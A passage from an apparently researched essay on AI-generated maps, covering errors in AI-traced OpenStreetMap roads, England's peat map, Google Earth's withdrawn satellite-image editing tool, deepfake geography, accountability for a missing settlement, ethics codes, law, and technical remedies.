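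| Refuse maps labelled as AI, when only 20 have labels | 80 | 14 (17.5%) | 14 |
| Check every map against places she knows | 81 | 5 (6%) | 4 |

In the third row, 6 of the 20 labelled maps are bad, the same proportion as among all the AI maps. If she refuses them, she barely reduces her risk and loses 14 good maps. Even with complete labels, she loses 35 good maps to avoid 15 bad ones. The last row assumes a check that catches 15 of the 20 bad maps and wrongly rejects 4 good ones. A real check may do better or worse, and she may not know the area well enough to do one. But a check can work better than either label rule because it is based on errors in the map itself.

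For this reason, the aim should be for people to trust each map according to its accuracy, rather than to trust maps more or less in general. Too little trust can also do harm. If residents dismiss an accurate flood map because an AI helped to make it, they may stay in houses that are about to flood. If AI maps continue to improve, trust in them ought to rise, so a survey that found it rising wouldn't necessarily be bad news.

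Readers can also trust a single map for some purposes and not others. Case and colleagues point out that people trust each other this way, for instance to repay a loan but not to drive well, and that someone might trust Google Maps to find the quickest route but not the most enjoyable one. Readers should treat machine-made maps the same way. Overture's layer is more reliable for Africa's total building area than for the position of any one house. An economist could reasonably use it, but a driver looking for a particular village should ask someone who has been there.

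## How does a machine-made map come to be treated as fact?

A driver won't check a map with someone who has been there unless she knows it may be wrong. Usually she sees only a route on her phone, and the company behind the app may have taken the roads from a database without checking them. Readers' psychology explains some of the trust in maps, but a map also gains authority when other people build on it. Each tends to assume that someone earlier checked it, and after a few rounds of copying it is hard to find out whether anyone did.

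### From a probability to a road

Facebook (now Meta) began tracing roads with AI for OpenStreetMap in 2017, starting with Thailand and Indonesia, where the map had relatively few roads. The OpenStreetMap Wiki page *Facebook AI-Assisted Road Tracing* lists 515,306 kilometres of new roads in Thailand by December 2018, including roads that other contributors added in the same period.

In a 2019 post on OpenStreetMap's website, Facebook's map team explained how a road gets from a satellite image to the map:

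1. As in building detection, a neural network gives each pixel a probability, and software turns the likely pixels into lines. It drops any line that repeats a road already in OpenStreetMap.
2. The remaining lines appear in magenta in an editing program called RapiD.
3. A mapper selects a line and clicks "Use This Feature" to accept it, or removes it.
4. The accepted line is then like any other newly drawn road. The mapper can correct it before uploading it to the public map.

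One of the team's developers wrote below the post that every road has a confidence value, and that the software shows only roads it finds with high probability. The finished map leaves out these values, so a road that barely passed the threshold looks the same as one the model was almost certain about. The tags the developers attach to a road also have no place for an error rate, even if the developers knew that one suggestion in ten was wrong in some region.

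The road now has a person's approval instead of a probability. This can be a big improvement, but only if the person looked carefully and could see what they needed to.

### What OpenStreetMap's contributors objected to

*Facebookstreetmap.com*, a 2018 thread on OpenStreetMap's forum, contains some of the angriest objections. A long-standing contributor named Tom complained that Facebook's mappers labelled ordinary rural roads in Thailand as "tracks", which is meant for farm and forest access. He also thought they cared more about quantity than quality. One Facebook account claimed to have drawn 33,800 roads in two months. Tom didn't believe the figure and said he had carefully drawn 5,000 in the same time.

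Another contributor, Russ, had ridden some of the new roads and found private drives labelled as residential streets and "roads" that ran through fields. He said the people checking them sat at desks in the United States. Both men said they were more or less giving up on OpenStreetMap, which would lose local knowledge that the software lacks.

Jeff, a member of Facebook's team, replied that the project covered only roads, and that some contributors found its lines too detailed and others not detailed enough. He explained that the team had once used more generous labels for tracks, until a local user visited a road and found it much worse than it looked in the satellite image. The team then chose the more cautious label to avoid sending drivers down bad roads.

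Some of the complaints about labels come from an unavoidable trade-off. If a farm track is labelled as a street, a driver may get stuck in a rice paddy, as a contributor named Peter feared. But a navigation app may avoid a village road that is labelled as a track and send people the long way round. Caution can't explain all of the errors, though, because Peter complained about tracks labelled as streets and Tom about roads labelled as tracks.

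Facebook had a serious checking process. A second person reviewed each mapper's work and looked for errors such as roads that crossed a river without a bridge or ran through a building. But the reviewers mostly worked from satellite images, as the model had, so if a dry creek looks like a dirt road from above, the model, the mapper and the reviewer can all make the same mistake.

Something like this seems to have happened in Taiwan. *Strange road in Taiwan mountain area drew by MapwithAI* (Supaplex, 2021) reported that the model mistook dry creeks and power lines for roads, and that hikers complained about mountain roads that had suddenly appeared on the map. Local contributors decided to delete all the roads that one heavy user of the tool had added, except those that someone had since edited.

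In Egypt, volunteers complained about an earlier set of roads that Facebook had added to OpenStreetMap. Yin, an engineer on the project, replied that the team had a manual checking process but had run into new difficulties in major cities, and accepted that removing all the roads might be the best solution. A commenter quoted on the wiki said that OpenStreetMap had removed them all, and accused Facebook of ignoring the project's code of conduct for automated edits. In *Addressing GeoAI Governance*, Niroshan and Carswell (2026) point out that no software enforces this code, so a bad batch of edits can go live before anyone objects.

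### What supporters answer

The best argument for using AI to map roads is that many places had no roads on the map. In *LSkalayo's Comments*, LSkalayo describes using an AI tool to add missing roads in several Mexican states, including in large new communities that mapmakers often overlook. According to Facebook, by 2020 people from 137 countries had used the tool to add more than 200,000 kilometres of roads.

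Even in the Thai thread, a contributor named Dave preferred having Facebook's help, though he admitted that the AI missed roads under trees and left others ending abruptly. Changing a label takes seconds, while drawing a road takes much longer. This is a fair point as long as someone changes the label. A remote valley with no local mappers gains the most from AI roads, but mistakes there are also likely to last longest.

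Supporters also say that a person verifies every road, but this is harder to assess. One contributor calculated from Facebook's demonstration video that the tool made mapping 2.6 times as fast. He or she worried that people in a hurry would go ten or twenty times as fast by accepting everything, and suggested that the software limit how fast anyone could upload. A developer replied that mappers had to select roads one by one, which prevented accidental bulk uploads, and that a sensible limit would be hard to set because mappers' speeds vary widely.

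LSkalayo found the tool eight times as fast as drawing by hand, which could be due to good suggestions or hasty checking. HeiGIT's *AI-assisted mapping*, from a research institute in Heidelberg, describes an experiment with 37 mappers in Ghana meant to find out what people change. It also warns that reviewers increasingly face more AI data than they can realistically check.

### Losing the label

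In Thailand and Indonesia, each of Facebook's roads had the tag "import=yes", so people could tell which roads came from Facebook. Several proposals in the angry thread depended on this. One contributor planned to display the tagged roads in a different style on his holiday maps. Others suggested keeping them out of route planning, marking them all as unpaved, or stripping their labels so that Thai users could start again.

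Later roads are harder to identify. Facebook's newer tag, "source=maxar", names the company that supplied the satellite images, and someone who traced a road by hand from the same images could use it too. Facebook's batches of edits also have a hashtag. According to the wiki, other people's batches often don't, although the name of the editing program can identify them. Contributors were already arguing about this when Reichert (2017) complained in *Facebook AI-Assisted Road Tracing* that someone apparently connected with Facebook had quietly changed the description of the tags after the community had discussed it.

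Labels showing which roads a model proposed make its errors easier to find. In an invented example, a region's map has 9,000 hand-drawn roads, of which 1% are wrong. A model proposes 1,000 more, 200 of them false, and mappers accept all the real ones and catch three-quarters of the false ones. The map gains 850 roads, of which 50, or about 6%, don't exist. The error rate for the whole map is still only 1.4%, which hides the higher rate among the added roads. Someone who wants to find the 50 false roads has to check 850 roads if the added ones are labelled and 9,850 if they aren't.

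If a map doesn't record which roads were made with AI, people can't count on working it out later. Andorful, Herfort and colleagues (2025), in *Transparency and Trust in Collaborative Mapping*, trained models to recognise AI-assisted roads in OpenStreetMap. The models did best on AI roads that no person had touched and worse on roads that mappers had edited, so a road's machine origin becomes harder to detect as people improve it. Information about when the edits took place helped, but those timing patterns changed over time.

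Buildings are somewhat better labelled. Heidelberg University's *AI-Generated Buildings in OpenStreetMap* summarises a study which found that source tags often identify AI-generated buildings, and that people modify them less often than other buildings. This might mean that the outlines are good, or that nobody is looking at them. The second explanation would be worrying, because OpenStreetMap relies on later visitors to catch earlier mistakes.

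When one map reuses another's data, an error that appears in both can seem to be independently confirmed. This can happen with the building layers that reuse OpenStreetMap's outlines. One contributor to the Thai thread mentioned that Facebook had also switched to OpenStreetMap for its maps worldwide. Someone who doubted a Thai road in OpenStreetMap and checked Facebook's map would find the same road there, and might take this as confirmation, although both lines came from Facebook's model.

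A model can also learn from the error. If developers train a new road detector on OpenStreetMap, a creek that someone accepted as a road becomes an example of a road. The new model proposes more creeks as roads, and mappers who have seen many such "roads" on the map are more likely to accept them. This may be part of what Andorful and colleagues mean by "validation-loop bias", which they list among the dangers to OpenStreetMap's data quality.

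Long before computers, false features stayed on maps because mapmakers copied one another. In the 1790s the explorer Mungo Park described a mountain range in West Africa to the cartographer James Rennell, who drew it far beyond anything Park could have seen. *Adding an AI tool to Google Earth shook our trust in maps* (Cheshire, 2026) describes how other mapmakers copied these "Mountains of Kong" for about a century. A French officer, Louis-Gustave Binger, showed in 1887–88 that the mountains didn't exist. Yet Cheshire, a professor of cartography in London, found them in the index of a 1936 Oxford atlas, according to the version of his article published by Stuff.

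### England's peat map

The US State Department's map of Africa, which showed Nigeria in the Sahara, was embarrassing, but nobody was likely to use it for planning. England's national peat map is a more serious case of officials relying on a faulty machine-made map. Natural England, the government's adviser on nature, released it in May 2025. Peat stores a lot of carbon, so the government wants to know where it is and what condition it is in.

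According to Agrimetrics, whose platform carries the data, the peat map's makers trained machine learning models on old and new field surveys. The models predicted peat elsewhere from satellite images, laser measurements of the ground's height, and records of geology and past land use. The map is therefore an estimate wherever no surveyor had dug.

Farmers soon compared the peat map with their own land. Farmers Weekly's *Flawed peat map risks land use and funding mistakes* quotes Cat Frampton, a Dartmoor farmer who found rock, water and even shadows labelled as peat. The National Farmers' Union's *Accurate baseline data ‘essential’ for new peatland map* reports that the map showed peat where there was none and missed some that was there. Farmers have good reason to notice land wrongly marked as peat, because the label might restrict what they can do with a field. Missing peat is easier to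 overlook, but it could lead a restoration scheme to pass over land that needs restoring.

By then the map had official standing, and its makers had promoted it as a guide to restoration and policy. *Incident 1159* in the AI Incident Database, a public list of reported AI failures, adds that the environment department allegedly used the faulty data in official communications, and that farmers and conservationists lost trust as a result. These reports describe a risk to farm incomes and land use, but they don't identify a farmer who lost money or a field that officials wrongly restricted.

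Natural England disclosed the map's limits, releasing it with the *England Peat Map Project Final Report* (2025), the code, and separate map layers showing accuracy and confidence. It also said the models generally performed well, which could be true across the country without making the map reliable for one Dartmoor farm. Someone who opened only the main layer would see peat marked where there is rock, and a government department that quotes a figure from the map in a speech will probably leave out how uncertain it is.

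### Google Earth, 30 and 31 July 2026

Facebook's roads and the peat map were honest attempts to show what is on the ground. On 30 July 2026, Google gave Google Earth users a tool that let them alter satellite pictures to show things that aren't there. They could zoom in on a place, tap "create image" and type what they wanted to see, and an image model called Nano Banana 2 would change the picture. Google suggested using it to show Pompeii as it was before the eruption, or how a planned house would look in the landscape.

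Open-source analysts, who investigate events using public information, tried other requests. NPR's *Google pauses AI satellite images, after fears of deepfakes in the sky* (2026) quotes one of them, Henk van Ess, who asked for a nuclear plant in Iran, refugees at the Mexican border and a bomb crater at a hospital in Gaza, and was refused nothing. NPR's reporter easily made pictures of Iran's Kharg Island on fire and the US Capitol under water.

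Google defended the tool that Thursday, saying it took misinformation seriously, blocked harmful topics, and put an invisible watermark in every image so that its other products could flag the image as AI-generated. It withdrew the tool the next day. Engadget's *Google rolls back the needless AI generation tools* quotes Google's statement, which begins by acknowledging that people "uniquely trust Google Earth for a reliable view of the world". Google said professionals had found good uses for the tool, but some people had shared screenshots that appeared to break its rules. It said it would work on "stronger guardrails".

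In its defence, Google also pointed out that other users never saw the invented images in the main version of Google Earth, as reported in Axios' *Google yanks satellite image editor after deepfake outcry* (2026). Some critics wrote as if this were not true. The Map Room's *Geospatial Trust Is Hard to Win and Terrifyingly Easy to Lose* (2026) quotes Ed Parsons, a former Google employee, as arguing that if anything on the screen might be generated, nobody can trust any of it. But a user who opened Google Earth without typing a request still saw the ordinary satellite images.

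The stronger criticism is about what happens after an image leaves Google Earth. In the Federation of American Scientists' *Google Introduces Deepfake Satellite Imagery* (2026), Matt Korda, who studies nuclear weapons, placed a fake Russian missile silo beside a real one and challenged readers to tell them apart. He objected that Google's watermark left checking to ordinary users, who won't run every alarming picture through a detector before sharing it. He also wrote that researchers had quickly disproved Google's claim that people could rely on the watermark check.

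Cheshire explains that fakes made by editing Google Earth images are especially hard to catch. When he asked ChatGPT for a satellite image of central London after a flood, the result looked plausible until he compared it with Google Earth and found misshapen buildings and crooked roads. An edited Google Earth image would pass that test. If someone used the tool to show the Eiffel Tower knocked down, the streets around it would still be in the right place because they came from a real photograph.

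Investigators often check other images against Google Earth's. After Malaysia Airlines flight MH17 was shot down over Ukraine in 2014, Russia's defence ministry published satellite images to blame Ukraine. The investigative group Bellingcat used Google Earth's images to show that the ministry's were fake.

### Deep fake geography, five years later

The Google Earth episode had been foreseeable for years. In 2021 Bo Zhao, who later co-wrote *Posthuman Cartography*, and several colleagues warned about "deep fake geography". OnGeo Intelligence's *When Satellite Images Lie* describes how Zhao demonstrated the problem by blending features of different real cities into convincing pictures of places that don't exist. He used a generative adversarial network, in which one neural network produces images and a second tries to tell them from real ones, so that the first learns to make better fakes.

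In 2021, making such a picture took training images and some skill with machine learning. By July 2026, it took only a one-sentence prompt. The fakes had also changed from invented cities to altered pictures of real places. An investigator can expose a city blended from two others by looking for the place and finding no match, but an edited picture of a real base matches the base everywhere except at the invented crater.

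People can fake satellite images without Google's tool. Earlier in 2026, during Iran's war with the United States and Israel, pictures of a badly damaged American base in Bahrain spread online. *Google Earth AI Fiasco Underscores Why Tech Firms Must Listen* (anlen and Gregory, 2026) reports that someone had added the destruction to real Google Earth images, and that the fakes had hundreds of thousands of views before BBC Verify and others exposed them. Removing the tool makes such pictures slower to produce, but people can still save an image and edit it elsewhere.

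### Fakes and honest mistakes

Deliberate fakes get more attention than maps with accidental, unmarked errors, but those maps probably do more damage to ordinary decisions. A fake picture of a crater usually concerns something newsworthy, so journalists and rival governments have a reason to check it. Such checks exposed the Bahrain pictures as fake. Few people have a reason to check a map that shows a creek in the Taiwanese mountains as a road, so a hiker may follow it before anyone notices the error.

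Honest errors can also spread more widely than deliberate fakes, because a model that confuses creeks with roads will do so wherever it runs, while a faker has to choose each target. People then use the resulting map for routine tasks, such as planning a delivery or deciding where to restore a bog, in which they don't expect to be deceived. Nobody seems to have added up the harm from either kind, so this comparison rests only on how the errors spread.

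In an emergency the order may be reversed. A fake picture of a burning oil terminal can cause panic within an hour, and a correction the next day won't undo it. Korda thinks such pictures could easily cause confusion and sway public opinion, but he doesn't expect them to start wars or change military targets by themselves.

Altered images and mistakes in genuine maps also need different checks. A watermark or a secure record of an image's origin could show that someone had altered a picture of Kharg Island. Even a perfect record of origin would not reveal mistakes in the peat map, which really did come from Natural England, though readers could use the record to find out whom to ask.

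### When people dismiss real images

Distrust can also do harm. Once people know that satellite images are easy to fake, someone exposed by a real one can dismiss it as fake. Researchers call this the *liar's dividend*. Jake Godin of Bellingcat told NPR that he expects governments to use this tactic more often. During the Iran war, people dismissed genuine evidence as AI, sometimes with the help of misleading analyses that looked technical, according to anlen and Gregory of the human rights organisation WITNESS.

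In the Bahrain case, real satellite images later showed that the base had been damaged, though not in the way the fake ones showed. Readers who believed the fakes had the wrong idea of the damage, but it was a bigger mistake to conclude, on hearing that the images were fake, that nothing had happened.

The obvious way to settle such disputes is to check other images, but these aren't always available. Korda says that in the spring of 2026 the satellite company Planet blocked the release of its images of the Middle East at the Trump administration's request. He also worries about governments that want to hide something. Blurring part of a map draws attention to it, and Korda had found more than 300 military sites in Israel and Turkey that the Russian company Yandex had blurred. Painting a realistic field over a missile silo would attract much less attention.

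Korda doubts that a faked satellite image would fool another country's military intelligence, which has its own sources. It would mostly affect people who depend on public images. A government might bomb a school and then publish an edited picture in which the school is still standing. Its own officials can find out what happened, but the pupils' families may have only the public satellite image to show a court, and the government's lawyers can now say that anyone could have faked the families' image.

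## Who is answerable for a map that a machine made?

The pupils' families may struggle to prove what happened, but they know whom they are accusing. When a relief convoy drives past a settlement because a machine-made map left it out, the residents may not even know whom to complain to, since several people helped make the map and each can blame someone else.

### One missing settlement and five people

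Imagine a riverside settlement of 200 thatched houses in a district with 2,000 other houses. A building detector gives most of the thatched houses a confidence score of about 0.6, and the publisher of the map layer removes everything below 0.65. Only 20 of the settlement's houses appear on the map, along with all 2,000 houses in the rest of the district. After a flood, an aid agency has 2,200 food parcels, one for each household in the district. It divides them in proportion to the number of mapped buildings in each area, so the settlement gets 22 parcels for 200 families.

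**The labeller** outlined roofs in training images a few years earlier and mistook some thatched ones for trees. She knew thatch was hard to see, but she didn't know that anyone would use the result to hand out food. She could have marked doubtful images if her employer had given her a way to do so and had not paid her by the image.

**The developer** could not have known how this settlement would score. But he could have compared the model's recall for thatched and metal roofs, as the auditors in Malawi did from outside, and collected more examples of thatch. That would have taken money and perhaps a few weeks.

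The data publisher knew that the cut-off would remove some real houses, but it didn't know whose. It could have released the low-scoring detections in a separate file and given people a way to report omissions, and these changes would have reached every user of the layer.

The mapmaker had an afternoon in which she could have looked at the satellite image, compared the layer with a second one, or written on the map that blank areas may be inhabited. If she called the map "Populated places", she made a claim that the publisher had not made.

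**The official** had no training in machine learning, and his trucks were waiting. But he was the only one of the five who knew food deliveries depended on the map. He could have phoned the district office, or held back a tenth of the parcels for places missing from the map.

None of them did anything outrageous, and any of the last four could probably have prevented or reduced the harm, but each had some reason to leave the checking to the others. If all five people have an independent 30% chance of catching the omission, all of them miss it 17% of the time. If each relies on the rest and the chance falls to 5%, they all miss it 77% of the time. The true figures would be worse, because several of these people would be looking at the same satellite image, so their checks would not be independent.

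### Is there a responsibility gap?

In 2004 the philosopher Andreas Matthias argued that learning machines create a *responsibility gap*. We normally blame people only for what they could foresee and control. When a machine learns its behaviour from examples, its makers may be unable to do either, in which case nobody can fairly be blamed for what it does.

The missing settlement fits this description only in part. The developer couldn't have predicted that these particular houses would fall below the cut-off, but it could have measured how often the model misses thatched roofs, and the publisher could have printed that figure. We already expect this of drug companies, which can't tell which patients will react badly to a medicine but are expected to find out how many do and print the figure on the packet.

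A real gap would require a failure that nobody could reasonably have tested for. Suppose the residents had just rebuilt their roofs with a material that appears in no existing image. The model would miss them and no one would be to blame, but somebody would still have to send more parcels. Being answerable for a map means owing the people it affects an explanation and, where possible, a repair, and someone can owe both without having done anything wrong.

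On that understanding, the settlement's residents have two obvious places to take a complaint, the agency and the publisher. The agency should answer for the parcels, because it chose to depend on the map and can send another truck. The publisher should answer for the map layer, because other agencies will keep using it until someone corrects it. Once a resident or a driver has reported the omission, neither the agency nor the publisher can plead ignorance after the next flood.

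Making the last decision does not make the official solely answerable. The anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish uses the term *moral crumple zone* for a person who takes the blame when a system they had little control over fails, as the front of a car takes the force of a crash. An official who has an hour to decide and a map that shows no uncertainty may well be in that position.

When an official types a request and an AI agent picks the layer and draws the map, no mapmaker gets the chance to check the work. *Toward Governance-Aware Autonomous GIS* (Subramanian and Jain, 2026) describes a hypothetical flood in which a prototype sends relief along roads that don't exist. The scenario is based on a 2023 test of GPT-4V, an OpenAI model that could read images. Researchers asked the model to describe walking routes on marked-up OpenStreetMap pictures, and it invented the route in every one of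 about 25 trials. The result is old by the standards of the field, but once such a test has been published, a company that sells the same model for planning routes can't call the failure unforeseeable.

### What cartographers have listed

Cartographers have mostly treated responsibility as one of several ethical issues. Kang and colleagues named five issues in their 2024 review of AI in cartography, and Kang and Wang discussed six in their paper on generative AI. *On the Ethics of Generative GeoAI*, a 2026 book chapter by Mai, Lao and colleagues, gives another list.

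| Concern | Kang and colleagues | Kang and Wang | Mai and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who owns and sells the map | Commodification | Copyright | |
| Who answers for it | Responsibility | | Accountability |
| Whose location it reveals | Privacy | | Privacy |
| Whom it treats worse | Bias | Bias | Bias |
| Whether anyone can explain or trace it | Transparency, explainability and provenance | Explainability | Explainability |
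| Whether it shows invented things | | Hallucination | Hallucination |
| Whether it comes out the same twice | | Reproducibility | |
| What it costs the environment | | Sustainability | |
| Whether people should rely on it | | | Trust |

*Commodification* means turning maps, and the data and models behind them, into things to sell. Kang and colleagues worry that charging for models will widen the gap between rich countries, which control most of the models, and poor ones. They also describe a case in which someone uploads free map data and a few paintings to a service, which returns the map in the style of the paintings. The user, the company and the painters could all claim the new style, and existing copyright law doesn't settle who owns it. Kang and Wang add another possible claimant, the cartographer whose design was used to train the model. These disputes over who profits from a map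 also bear on who answers for it, because a company that claims to own a map will find it harder to deny responsibility for its errors.

Sustainability is a concern because training and running large models uses a lot of energy. It differs from the other concerns in that the resulting emissions do the same damage whether the map is right or wrong.

Provenance and reproducibility matter most for the settlement. To explain why the houses were missing, an investigator needs the version of the layer that the agency used, the date of the satellite image and the scores. If the publisher has since replaced the model and kept no copy, the explanation may be lost. Kang and colleagues ask how anyone can archive models that change so quickly. Kang and Wang hold that others must be able to reproduce a disaster map.

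The review covers responsibility only briefly. Kang and colleagues ask who should answer for an AI's "choices", which they call metaphorical, and find the question hard partly because people disagree about what makes a map unethical. That seems too pessimistic, because we don't need a general definition of an unethical map to see that 200 families with 22 parcels are owed an explanation.

The lists also name risks better than they document them. Subramanian and Jain illustrate eight issues in mapping systems built on language models, and they acknowledge that three of their illustrations are documented cases involving other or older technology, while the rest are hypothetical or conceptual. One of the documented cases is the fitness app Strava, whose public map of users' exercise routes revealed the locations of military bases in 2018.

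### What professional codes ask

The GIS Certification Institute certifies people who work with geographic information systems. Its code sets out their obligations to society, to employers and funders, to colleagues and the profession, and to individuals in society. Kang and colleagues point to three omissions: the code does not require deep engagement with the communities on the map, it covers people but not the environment, and it places no obligations on professionals after they have delivered the map.

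For the settlement, the lack of any duty after delivery is the most serious gap, because that is when the mapmaker would find out what was missing. The complaint about engagement is a little harsh, because the institute endorses a code written by URISA, an association for people who use information systems in local and regional planning. According to DiBiase, that code has 45 guidelines, one of which encourages professionals to strive for "broad citizen involvement", from defining the problem to making the decision. Under others, they should identify risks and ways to reduce them. A mapmaker who took these guidelines seriously would have put a warning on the blank areas.

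The institute also has rules of conduct for the people it certifies. DiBiase notes that these follow the same headings as URISA's code but focus on what professionals should not do. Prohibitions work well against faking data but less well against failing to check, which is what went wrong here.

A code of this kind also covers few of the five people. The mapmaker may hold a certificate, but the labeller, the developer and the official probably don't. The Locus Charter, a set of ten principles, is meant for anyone who uses location data, but signing it is voluntary. One of its principles warns that bias can remove groups from maps that bring them rights or services, which closely matches the settlement's problem.

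### Twenty-four guidelines and a checklist

*Geospatial Ethical Frameworks*, by Specht and Kent, describes an abundance of such documents. *Crossing Boundaries* (Oluoch, 2024) compares 16 guidelines for AI, from bodies such as UNESCO, Google and the OECD, with eight for geographic technology, including the Locus Charter. The comparison does not include the institute's code.

All 16 AI guidelines mention fairness, but only one of the eight geographic guidelines does. Justice, dignity and autonomy each appear in 12 or 13 of the AI guidelines and only one of the geographic ones. All eight geographic guidelines mention consent, compared with 12 of the 16 AI guidelines. Accountability appears in all 16 AI guidelines and six of the geographic ones.

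Part of the difference may be vocabulary, since seven of the eight geographic guidelines do mention bias and discrimination. A count of values also can't show whether a document imposes any obligations. Still, the emphasis on consent suits people whose phones reveal where they are, and the International Geographical Union's ethical guidelines (2025) likewise raise privacy concerns about automated tracking and high-resolution imaging. Consent does not help the settlement's residents, who lost out because they were not in the data.

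*An Operational Ethical Framework for GeoAI* (2026), a study from Namseoul University in South Korea, tries to combine the two traditions. It draws on 16 policy documents and 16 academic papers published since 2019. Coders went through them for ethical principles, treating words such as "must" as a sign of a core principle and "should" as a sign of an indirect one, then merged the results under twelve headings:

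- privacy of location
- origin and quality of data
- spatial fairness
- transparency
- accountability
- safety
- human oversight
- public benefit
- participation
- management over the whole life of a system
- prevention of misuse
- inclusion

Each heading comes with a checklist, which the study offers for use in buying and auditing systems as well as building them.

Two of the checklists would have helped the settlement. The spatial fairness checklist requires a team to compare recall between regions and between dense and sparse areas, which might have exposed the problem with thatch if the test data included enough of it. The accountability checklist requires a named person to take responsibility, keep records, and provide a route for appeals and redress. The section on human oversight adds that a team should decide in advance when a person must step in, such as when a map covers a critical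 zone. A flooded riverbank that appears empty would be a sensible trigger.

Each of the twelve headings appears in between 56% and 81% of the documents, and the coders mostly classified the passages in the same way. This agreement is decent evidence of what institutions and scholars currently recommend, but weaker evidence that following the recommendations prevents harm, especially as many of the documents draw on one another. The headings can also conflict, as the study acknowledges. Publishing every low-scoring detection would make the layer more transparent, but it would also expose houses whose owners have reason to fear a demolition department.

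### DiBiase's case for practice

An official has no checklist for weighing those houses against a flood. DiBiase argues that ethics is more than following a code, and that professionals get better at it by working through hard cases. He would still keep the codes. Students use them to judge the cases, and in doing so learn what the codes leave open.

His students at Penn State follow a seven-step guide by the philosopher Michael Davis. They state the problem, check the facts, identify the people and rules involved, list at least three options, test each one, choose, and then ask how to avoid facing the same decision again. To test an option, they ask whether it would do less harm than the others, whether they would want to read about it in a newspaper, and whether they would still think it a good choice if they were the ones it hurt.

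In one case discussed by students, a junior employee has to map the areas eligible for a radioactive waste store on a single page, where the smallest areas would disappear. Students often suggest using a larger map or talking to the supervisor's boss. Some propose a web map, overlooking the 4% of Pennsylvanians who lack adequate broadband. Those with a background in cartography tend to find the neat solution of drawing the small areas as dots.

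The mapmaker in the flood could use the same method. Her two obvious options are to use the layer or refuse to. Having to find others might lead her to mark the blank areas "not checked" or to ring someone in the district. If she imagines living in the settlement, using the layer without a warning looks much worse.

There is less evidence that such teaching changes what people do at work. In a 2023 survey, 41 of the 42 students who responded agreed that DiBiase's workshop was worthwhile, but they had only just finished it. Few other students may be getting similar teaching. A graduate student searched the main reference work for geographic information science for words such as "ethics" and "moral", and found them in only five of its 36 entries on cartography and visualisation.

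Mapmakers also need some power to act on their judgement. Leo Dillon, a cartographer at the US State Department, recalls being ordered early in his career to put a dubious missile threat on a map of American military targets. He could see what was wrong with it, but a junior employee in that position needs a manager who will listen or a rule that lets him refuse.

### What the law requires

DiBiase accepts a criticism from Kevin Pomfret, a specialist in geospatial law, that teaching in the field includes too much ethics and too little law. There isn't much AI-specific law to teach for most machine-made maps.

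The European Union's AI Act places its heaviest duties on systems for "high-risk" uses, and its list of those uses does not include making maps. The list does include systems that help public authorities decide whether people qualify for essential benefits, and systems that set priorities for dispatching emergency services. A general-purpose building detector is therefore probably not high-risk, but a system that used its output to decide which flooded streets get ambulances first might be. A poverty map that ranks districts is harder to classify, because the entry on benefits concerns individual people's eligibility.

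Even the developers of high-risk systems have time to prepare. The National Law Review reported in July 2026, in *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force*, that an amendment had postponed their duties to 2 December 2027 for the listed uses and to 2 August 2028 for AI inside regulated products such as machinery.

The Act has separate transparency duties for generated content, which the original 2024 text scheduled for 2 August 2026. The amended law may give extra time to companies whose image generators were already on sale by then. Providers have to mark synthetic images so that software can recognise them, and people who use AI to make a deepfake generally have to disclose it. The definition of a deepfake covers convincing false images of existing places, so a satellite picture with an invented bomb crater could well count. These rules for synthetic pictures don't fit a layer of building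 outlines well. The Act also mainly concerns systems that companies sell in the EU or whose output people use there, which leaves out most of the places where a map is likely to be missing a settlement.

Older kinds of law may matter more. Data-protection law applies when a map can identify someone, so it helps people who are shown in too much detail but not people who are left off the map. Product liability is more promising. In *Brocklesby v. United States* (1985), which followed a plane crash, an American appeals court upheld a verdict against Jeppesen, a publisher of aeronautical charts, even though the faulty landing procedure on its chart had come from the government.

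Pilots pay for their charts and have to rely on them, so a court might treat a free building layer with a disclaimer differently. New EU product liability rules, which apply to products that reach the market after 9 December 2026, cover software but do not treat information as a product. A driver might therefore have a claim over a defective navigation app, but a claim over a faulty file of building outlines would probably fail.

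That leaves the aid agency, which decided where the parcels went. If it belongs to the United Nations, it is generally immune from lawsuits in national courts, so the 200 families would have to rely on whatever complaints procedure it has set up.

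## Which remedies have been tried, and what do they achieve?

The 200 families can complain only after the food parcels have gone out. Other remedies are meant to work earlier, on the data, the model, the design of the map or the people who check it. Each suits some faults better than others:

| Fault | Example | Remedies aimed at it |
|---|---|---|
| Omission | Thatched houses missing from a building layer | Local training data, reweighting, mapping by residents |
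| Distortion | A poor village that looks richer than it is | Correcting the estimates, reporting errors by place |
| Invention | A second Burkina Faso | Keeping data apart from style, human review, plausibility checks |
| Excess authority | A shaky estimate that officials quote as fact | Showing uncertainty, labels, records of origin |

### Training on the places a model misses

The obvious remedy for omission is to collect more examples of what the model has seen too little of. Long's dataset of Chinese urban villages does this for very crowded districts, with 1,000 detailed images, 700 of them for training. The best of four models trained on these images found 87% of the building area in the test images, while an older design with the same training found 79%. Roads were harder to detect, with a best recall of 65%, partly because many are just gaps between buildings that the labellers judged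 passable. There are no scores for the same models without this training, so the figures don't show how much the local examples helped.

Labelling local examples can take fairly little work. The model in *Fast Building Segmentation From Satellite Imagery and Few Local Labels* learned from 527 outlines, compared with the 1.75 million that Google's labellers drew for Africa. It found 87% of the buildings held back for testing, and its counts of buildings in 200-metre squares were close to the true ones (an R² of 0.93). So few outlines were enough because the model had to work only in the area covered by its own images. If an outline takes a minute to draw, 527 would take about nine hours. A relief team would also need sharp, recent images and someone who can train a model.

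*Detection of Settlements in Tanzania and Mozambique by Many Regional Few-Shot Models* (2023) applies the same idea to larger areas, tuning a separate model for each region because neighbouring settlements tend to look alike. The researchers judged the models by how many settlements they found that an existing map had missed, which is a good test of a remedy for omission. The approach showed promise, but images from Europe's Sentinel-2 satellites were too coarse to show small settlements well, a problem that more labels can't solve.

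Developers can also weight errors differently during training. Group distributionally robust optimization concentrates on whichever group currently has the largest error, instead of minimising the average error. In the imaginary town of 1,000 buildings, it would have focused on reducing errors in the informal settlement before those in the formal districts.

*FairRSFM* (2026) sets up a comparison of this method with others, using biomes (broad types of habitat, such as desert or rainforest) as the groups. All of the methods leave the large satellite model unchanged and train only the last part, which reduces the computing needed. But developers have to name the groups in advance, so a team that balances errors between deserts and rainforests may still miss slums in both.

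Helping the worst-served group can make a model less accurate for everyone else. *Latent Domain Modeling Improves Robustness to Geographic Shifts* (2025) compares methods on both counts and shows that the size of this loss depends on the method. The best methods gave the model location information and also trained it to predict which region an image came from. They were the most accurate for the worst-served group, and no competing method beat them on both counts. Standard methods that used region labels without coordinates mostly had the worst trade-off. A developer who says that fairness would reduce accuracy too much should therefore say which methods the team tried.

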